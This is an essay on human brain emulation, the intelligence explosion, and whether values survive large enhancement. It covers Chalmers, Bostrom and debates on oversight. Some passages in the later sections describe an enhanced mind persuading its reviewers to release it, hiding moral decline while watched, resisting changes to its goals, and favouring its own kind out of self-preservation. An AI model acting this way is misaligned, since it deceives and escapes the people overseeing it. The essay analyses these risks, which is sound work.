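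A claim that intelligence would grow exponentially means little without a stated measure of intelligence. A count would be clearer, such as how many problems of a certain kind an emulation solves in a day. Chalmers suggests looking at an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and then asking which other abilities rise with it. He thinks scientific ability is more likely to rise with programming ability than the ability to be happy is.

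### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machine intelligence could grow in this self-reinforcing way. If people built a machine that was better than any human at every intellectual task, it could also design better machines than people could, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

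Chalmers turns this into an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

He expects the first step within centuries and each of the others within decades, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents intelligent beings from using their abilities. An emulation would establish the first premise. Emulation isn't an extendible method, so the second premise would require successfully modifying the emulation or getting help from some other kind of AI.

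The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If an emulated neuroscientist made herself 10% better at improving brains, and each later version achieved another 10%, she would be more than 100 times as good at it after 49 rounds. Her ability would grow exponentially with the number of rounds, but how fast it grew in calendar time would depend on how long each round took.

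Chalmers thinks diminishing returns would be the most serious flaw in the argument's structure. Suppose the first improvement raises an emulated mind's ability by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. An infinite number of rounds would then raise its ability by only about 21%. Milder diminishing returns needn't impose a ceiling. If each gain were 10% divided by the number of the round (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), its ability would grow without limit, but it would take about 620 rounds to double.

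The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that intelligence can keep increasing by smaller and smaller amounts without ever passing a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that his argument rules this out by definition, because each new system must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but it leaves open whether such a series of systems is possible. Chalmers accepts that he has no decisive argument that it is, and says that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

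His positive evidence is that small differences in ability sometimes produce enormous differences in results. He suggests that Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and most people could not. This example is weaker than it looks, because Turing built on decades of other people's mathematics, and Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer working in Germany by 1941. A small advantage in ability may decide who makes a discovery first without making many more discoveries possible.

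Research in general provides better evidence. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because the easy ideas had gone. The doubling continued because companies hired the extra researchers. Emulations could meet a similar need by copying themselves, as long as there were enough computers to run them.

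Chalmers also reports a teacher's parody of Good's argument. If we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at everything, including training teachers, that teacher could train a better one, and education would explode. Nobody expects this to happen, partly because pupils' brains limit how much they can learn, however good the teaching. An emulation that could redesign its own brain might escape that limit. But a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better, and a designer of minds who is 10% better might not produce minds that are 10% better.

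How quickly returns diminish may depend on what intelligence is. Sotala contrasts two possibilities. Intelligence might have a compact theory, like the theory of relativity, and understanding it could improve many abilities at once. Or it might be more like a Swiss army knife, a collection of separate tricks that engineers would have to improve one by one. The human brain, with its many specialised regions, looks at least partly like a collection of tricks. An emulation inherits that design, so it may be a harder starting point for an intelligence explosion than a program designed to be easy to change.

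On the other hand, human intelligence is probably not close to the highest possible. Chalmers points out that evolution has produced only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. This is a good reason to think that more intelligent minds could exist, but it gives little indication of how quickly anyone could develop one from a copied human brain.

### Speed explosions, factories and numbers

The researchers who design faster computers could also be emulations running on them. Ray Solomonoff described this "speed explosion" in 1985, and Yudkowsky later gave a simple version. Suppose that researchers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The total is

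2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The series adds up to four years because everything after the first 2 is half of the total, so the first 2 must be the other half. In theory, there would be infinitely many doublings within those four years. Chalmers notes that if each new generation were also 10% more intelligent, intelligence would become infinite too.

The time needed to manufacture chips would prevent this result. Suppose that each doubling needs 18 months of thinking and six months to build and test the new chips. Faster minds would shorten only the thinking. The first doubling would still take two years, the second 15 months and the third ten and a half months, but no later one would take less than six months. Speed would eventually double about every six months, which is ordinary exponential growth, rather than becoming infinite after four years. After ten years, 14 doublings would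 have made the emulations about 16,000 times as fast, but they would probably have met the limits that communication and heat place on running speed long before that. Sotala also mentions the time needed to build computers as a possible bottleneck.

Software can improve without new factories. Sotala cites a report on a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better methods for about 43,000. But mathematicians understood exactly what that software was doing. Better methods for simulating neurons would make an emulation cheaper or faster to run, but not cleverer. Improving the way it thinks would require knowledge of the brain that researchers would have to get partly from slow experiments on living cells.

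Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers could bring something close to superintelligence even if better designs proved impossible. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would have to think roughly 160 million times as fast as a person. An emulation running only a million times as fast as a person would already need hardware small enough to fit into a small room. Much of the Manhattan Project's time also went on building huge plants to make uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not have finished in a second.

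Exponential growth is most plausible in the number of emulations. *Digital Minds*, a paper on research questions about such minds, quotes Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's prediction that the number of these minds could "grow exponentially or super-exponentially, until limited by other constraints". If every emulation earned enough in a year to pay for one more, the number would double every year. But a constraint such as the supply of chips could soon limit this growth. If the world had only enough chips for about 2,000 emulations, growth from a single emulation would have to slow after 11 doublings unless manufacturers made more chips.

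AI development is the nearest real case of recursive improvement. AI companies now use their models to help write and test the software for later ones. This is the kind of loop Good had in mind, but the companies have also been adding chips and researchers, so it is difficult to say how much of the progress comes from the loop. An AI model is also much easier to improve than a copy of somebody's brain, because engineers can retrain it at will.

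Emulations' abilities could grow exponentially for a time, particularly if more and more copies share the research. Growth could easily be slower if each improvement to the brain is harder to find than the last. Faster-than-exponential growth seems unlikely to last, because experiments and building work would have to speed up along with the thinking.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. Intelligent beings might be able to create more intelligent successors but decide not to. Emulations would have a particular reason to hesitate, because they would be altering themselves. A woman who chose emulation to watch her grandchildren grow up may not want to become so much more intelligent than them that she can hardly talk to them.

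## Would the values survive a large enhancement of intelligence?

An emulation that became far more intelligent might reason its way to new moral values, or the changes to its brain might alter its values by accident. Philosophers have mostly debated whether intelligence alone would change what someone values.

### Hume, Kant and Bostrom

Hume thought that reason alone can't move anyone to act. Helen may work out that Frank will be lonely at Christmas, but she will visit him only if she also wants him not to be lonely. On this view, greater intelligence would make Helen better at getting what she wants without changing what she ultimately wants.

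In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a similar claim about all possible minds. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence, high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent program could therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

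The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs about right and wrong do motivate people by themselves, a very intelligent agent might still never form those beliefs, or might have a stronger desire that overrode them. Bostrom also borrows Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

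Kant believed that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Some moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, similarly expect better reasoners to discover more of those facts. Chalmers points out that if Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an explosion of intelligence could bring an explosion of morality. An enhanced Helen might then give up some of her values after seeing that they were mistaken. This would disappoint anyone who wanted to preserve her exactly, but it might make her a better person. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. He also notes that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, which ordinary cleverness wouldn't supply.

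Bostrom's thesis is plausible. If it is true, a superintelligence with Helen's values could exist, but enhancing Helen wouldn't necessarily produce one, and Bostrom himself warns that enhancement could easily corrupt an emulation's goals. Chalmers adds that many discussions of AI assume a mind whose goals are separate from its reasoning, and that this isn't obviously true of human minds. If an argument about farming persuades Helen to stop eating meat, a follower of Hume will say she always disliked suffering and has learned a new fact, while a follower of Kant may say the argument gave her a new value. Her brain may not contain a boundary between goals and reasoning clear enough to settle which of them is right.

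Helen would have a reason to protect her values during enhancement. Bostrom argues that agents are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have those goals later, so they should resist changes to them. But he makes exceptions for an agent that changes a goal to win other people's trust, that wants to become more compassionate, or that discards a value because it takes up a lot of memory and rarely affects what the agent does. Many moral values are like that, since few people ever have to refuse an order to falsify a safety report. People also often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are.

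### Are more intelligent people more moral?

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Psychologists can't test the same assumption on enhanced people, because none exist, so they can only compare people who already differ in intelligence.

Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, compared intelligence with moral judgment in three studies of 675 people. Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve up to 45 logic problems, and North Americans took a short vocabulary test. All of them judged dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.02 with approval of the harm and 0.04 with a preference for respecting the individual's rights. The researchers had expected more intelligent people to approve of the harm more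 often, but their analysis found that no link was about seven times more credible than a link in that direction.

Earlier studies used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of riddles with tempting wrong answers. According to Bostyn and colleagues, one study of 41 people found a correlation of 0.39 between scores on this test and approval of the harm. Larger studies of 246 to 316 people found correlations of 0.15, 0.08 and zero. The test measures willingness to reconsider a first answer as well as ability. Bostyn and colleagues suspect this willingness matters more than ability, perhaps because people who take longer to answer have time for their initial horror to fade.

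Studies of children and teenagers are also inconclusive. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, found no significant correlation between intelligence and moral development in 129 children aged six to eight, though a study of that size could easily miss a weak one. The review *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes research in which academically gifted students tended to score higher on a standard test of moral reasoning, but not consistently. Another review, *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, found only 11 studies of general intelligence and moral development.

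Intelligence seems to be correlated with some values and habits in adults. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports on research with more than 15,000 Australians. More intelligent participants were more likely to value independence, kindness and concern for everyone's welfare, and less likely to value security, tradition and conformity. *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (PsyPost) describes a study of military recruits. Among the men, each additional standard deviation of ability was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of giving to charity and a 31% higher likelihood of voting. For example, if 20% of men with average ability gave, about 28% of men one standard deviation above them would. Ability also tends to lead to more education and money, which could explain some of these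 differences.

These links can depend on a person's earlier life. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* used data on 24,140 people in the UK to study whether they thought others could generally be trusted. More intelligent people were more trusting, but PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that the link was only about half as strong among people with disadvantaged childhoods. Two emulations with the same enhancement might therefore change differently.

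Existing values may also influence what people do with their intelligence. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* presents a model in which liberals rely more exclusively than conservatives on arguments about individuals, such as whether someone suffers or is treated unfairly. More able people are better at recognising these arguments, so the model predicts that ability will increase support for opinions that such arguments favour, most strongly among liberals. If this is right, enhancement might make someone apply her existing values more consistently, which could still change many of her opinions.

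All these studies compare different people, so they don't show what would happen if one person became more intelligent. They also cover only the normal human range. A sample of 675 people is too small to detect a correlation of 0.05. Nobody knows whether such a link would stay the same at higher levels of intelligence, but if it did and were causal, raising someone's intelligence by ten standard deviations would shift her moral attitudes by half a standard deviation.

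### Changes that nobody intended

Enhancement could also alter values because many parts of the brain serve several purposes. Engineers trying to improve an emulation's memory would probably start with the hippocampus. People with damage there are less willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several, so strengthening it might also shift moral judgements, though nobody knows in which direction. Dopamine is another likely target because it affects working memory and motivation. In Crockett's experiment, a drug that raises dopamine reduced volunteers' extra concern for a stranger's pain. A similar adjustment might improve an emulation's concentration but make it care less about others, and an intelligence test would not detect the loss of concern.

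Even an enhancement that left every emotion intact could upset the balance between feeling and reasoning. Suppose Helen is alone in Frank's flat and thinks of reading his private letters. She feels a pang of shame and doesn't read them. An enhanced Helen might feel the same pang, but before it passed she might also think of many good reasons to read the letters.

Greater understanding can also destroy a concept that a value depends on. Suppose Helen gives her nephew Tom £50 because he worked hard for his exams, and gives nothing to his brother Ben, who didn't bother. She thinks people should get what they deserve, and that Tom deserves a reward because both boys were free to work and only he chose to. The enhanced Helen understands brains so well that she can explain why Tom can sit still for three hours and Ben can't. The causes are their genes, their sleep and a teacher who liked one of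 them, and she finds nothing left over that is Tom's own free effort.

She could now give both boys £50 because neither deserves more than the other. She could go on rewarding Tom because rewards encourage work. Or she could decide that "deserving" only ever meant making an effort, whatever caused the effort. Each option keeps something of her old value, but she can't use that value to choose between them because the old Helen never had to separate them. Many philosophers think a choice can be free even if it has causes, so the concept of deserving might survive, though other concepts might not.

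Bostrom mentions in a footnote the general problem that an agent that changes its view of what kinds of things exist may have to translate its goals into the new terms. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper. It is particularly hard to prevent because it results from understanding the world better, which is the purpose of enhancement.

### Would the enhanced being still be Helen?

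Chalmers considers someone whose enhancements eventually give them a completely different cognitive architecture. He thinks it is reasonable to say the person survives if engineers change one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. This extends his argument about replacing a brain bit by bit, but it is less secure because an enhanced part, unlike a replacement, is meant to do something different from the original. Helen might also lose a little of herself at each stage, as with gradual uploading.

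Schneider worries that people could end their lives by trying to enhance their minds. In *Artificial You*, she imagines a shop called the Center for Mind Design, where customers can buy brain chips that give them extraordinary mathematical ability or the calm of a Zen master. Patternists hold that a person is a pattern, and each chip would change that pattern, so they need to say which changes a person can survive. Too strict a rule would mean that learning French kills you, while too loose a rule would let a person survive as a being with nothing in common with the original. Schneider doesn't think anyone has a good answer, which is a reason for customers to be careful.

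In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would take someone far beyond what people can currently do. He thinks that much of what people value makes sense only at a human level. For example, Helen enjoys playing chess with Frank because either of them might win, but a radically enhanced Helen would find their games as dull as noughts and crosses. Agar also argues that her approving of the change afterwards wouldn't justify it. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, the replaced townspeople are content and don't want their old lives back, but their contentment doesn't give anyone else a reason to join them.

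Growing up is a difficult case for Agar's argument. A six-year-old might be horrified to hear that she will lose interest in hide-and-seek and start to enjoy talking about mortgages, but few adults think she should stay six. Agar could answer that growing up is normal for humans, though it isn't clear why that should matter so much. It seems more important that a child knows adults who remember being six and can tell her which losses she will mind, while the first person to undergo radical enhancement would have no such guide.

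The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why this makes the choice difficult. Some experiences teach you something you couldn't have learned without having them, and some also change what you care about. Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. People normally choose by imagining each outcome and deciding which they prefer, but someone who has never been a vampire can't properly imagine being one, and the vampires who recommend it have preferences that were changed by becoming vampires. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

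Helen mainly wants to know whether she would remain honest and kind, so Paul's advice may suit her less well than it would suit someone curious. Her question is partly about conduct. She can ask whether enhanced people still keep their promises to their friends without knowing how it feels to be enormously intelligent. If other emulations had already had the same enhancement, their behavior would be useful evidence, but she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her values or theirs.

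### One per cent at a time

Suppose that each of 100 small enhancements keeps 99% of the values Helen has at that point. If the losses accumulate independently, the share that remains is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the size of each loss.

| Share of values that each step keeps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
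| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically none |

To illustrate independence, suppose Helen has 1,000 separate moral commitments and each step replaces ten at random. Some steps will hit commitments that have already been replaced, so about 366 of the originals will remain after 100 steps. If every step affected the same ten fragile commitments, 990 would remain, whereas none would if every step affected a different ten. The 37% is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, and nobody has measured how much of a person's values any enhancement would keep. A simple count also treats all commitments as equally important, although losing her reluctance to deceive people would matter much more than losing her dislike of queue-jumping.

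Continuity can hold throughout this process even though most of the similarity disappears. Each Helen shares 99% of her values with the one before, remembers being her, and carries on with her plans. But similarity, unlike identity, fades over a chain of such steps. In the same way, on a strip of paper that shades from red to yellow, you can't tell any patch from its neighbours, but the two ends look completely different.

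Each of a hundred enhancements in a row could therefore meet Chalmers's condition for survival and still leave, at the end, someone whom Helen would dislike. She would have survived on a theory that requires only an unbroken chain, but on Parfit's view her direct psychological connections with the final being matter too, and those would be much weaker. People already accept much of this in ordinary life, since an 80-year-old may share few opinions with the student she used to be. An enhanced emulation could change just as much within a few years.

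### Small steps, saved states and reviewers

Taking small steps helps only if someone compares each new version of Helen with the original. All 100 steps would be allowed under a rule that each version must share at least 99% of its values with the previous one. If each version instead had to share at least 90% with the original Helen, the process would stop at the eleventh step, when the figure fell to 89.5%.

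Losses this small would be difficult to measure. If Helen's moral judgements were as changeable as those in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, where 14% switched sides within about a week, she would agree with her own earlier answers about 86% of the time. On a test with 1,000 dilemmas, chance alone would typically move this score by about one percentage point, as much as the loss the examiners were looking for. They would need roughly 10,000 dilemmas to detect such a loss reliably. At one minute per dilemma and $8,000 per hour of emulated thought, each round of testing would cost about $1.3 million.

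Slow changes would take even longer to find. If each enhancement needed a year's trial, testing 100 of them would take a century of Helen's life, or 20 calendar years if she ran at five times normal speed. A company with faster competitors might not wait that long.

A saved copy of an earlier state makes every step technically reversible, but the enhanced Helen might refuse to go back. She would lose everything she had learned since the copy was made, and on some theories of identity she would die. She might also think, perhaps correctly, that her new values were better. Someone else would therefore need the authority to restore the old version, and Helen would have to agree to this before the first enhancement.

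One candidate for that role is an unenhanced copy of Helen. The copy knows what Helen cared about better than any outsider does, and would notice if the enhanced Helen had stopped visiting Frank. But the copy would have to judge someone far more intelligent than herself. Chalmers warns that a superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade people to release it from a virtual world. The enhanced Helen could persuade the copy even more easily, because she would remember being unenhanced and know which arguments used to work on her.

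The copy might also mistake an improvement for corruption, just as the prejudiced man's backup would disapprove of his tolerance. If the enhanced Helen gave Ben £50, the copy might conclude that she had stopped caring about fairness. A series of copies, each one step behind the next, would find the reasoning easier to follow, but this would bring back the problem of the chain. The original Helen could instead judge familiar matters, such as whether the new version lies to her friends, while a copy one step behind checked the arguments that the original couldn't follow. Either reviewer should be able to halt the process. This would catch obvious moral decline, but a clever enough mind could hide its decline by behaving well while it knew that others were watching.

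As another precaution, Chalmers suggests that designers could give the first minds above human level a strong aversion to creating further ones, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to continue. He also recommends starting in virtual worlds, although he doubts that these could contain a superintelligence for long. Giving an emulation this aversion would itself change a person's values, so it would require that person's consent.

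### Enhancing someone trustworthy

Some people hope that a carefully enhanced emulation could be a trustworthy superintelligence. An emulation of a decent person would already have the good values that designers have to give an ordinary AI. Chalmers thinks emulations would probably share the basic values of the people they came from, and that we at least understand human faults well. He accepts that their less basic values could change with their situation. For instance, an instinct for self-preservation might lead emulations to value emulations more highly than biological people do.

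In a 2026 LessWrong memo, djbinder gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. Human emulation will almost certainly arrive after AI that is already very capable and much easier to improve. Everyone would therefore have to stop developing better AI while waiting for the enhanced emulation, which is unlikely without a worldwide ban. djbinder puts the chance that such a ban holds and emulations are useful at about 1%. That figure is only a rough guess, but the timing objection is still strong because it requires only that AI development continues.

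djbinder also doubts that a human brain is a better starting point. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and a large increase in intelligence would be a far bigger intervention. Its effects might be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose structure the engineers had chosen themselves. The memo argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside AI models and will have put more effort into making them safe. This comparison is less certain, because being able to inspect every number in a model is different from understanding what the model wants. But it applies to emulations too, since engineers could inspect every simulated synapse and still not know what Helen wanted.

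Preserving Helen's values perfectly wouldn't be enough to make her safe for other people. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley calls it dangerously false to assume that people are automatically on humanity's side because they have human values. A person can have human desires without wanting other people to get what they desire. People need locks, courts and police because their interests conflict, and few dictators have served their citizens well. Dearnaley concedes that dictators may be an unrepresentative sample, but they are the closest examples we have of people with almost unchecked power.

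Helen is decent by ordinary standards, but she let Frank take the blame for a scraped car. With ordinary abilities, she risked being found out every time the neighbour mentioned it. If her intelligence were enhanced and she kept the same weakness, she could make sure nobody ever suspected her, and she might be hiding much greater harm than a scrape.

People also disagree about what a good superintelligence would do. A devout Catholic and a secular liberal could both be honest and kind, yet use their power in opposite ways on abortion or assisted dying. Choosing whom to enhance would therefore mean choosing whose values should prevail. Enhancing a group with varied values might be safer, since its members could restrain one another. However, Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* warns that they would compete, and that whoever improved fastest could dominate the rest.

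Hanson has argued that it matters more for artificial minds to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that minds much more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little reason to obey our laws. Dearnaley wants a legal system run by an AI that is at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation and trustworthy enough to control that emulation. But anyone who could build that AI would already have the trustworthy superintelligence that the emulation was supposed to provide.

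A reader commenting on Dearnaley's post proposes editing, monitoring and controlling an emulation until it is safe, and admits that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on something like a human mind. The plan would also remove much of the reason for starting with a person. To delete Helen's selfishness without harming her kindness, engineers would need to know which changes make a mind trustworthy, and they could probably use that knowledge on an ordinary AI.
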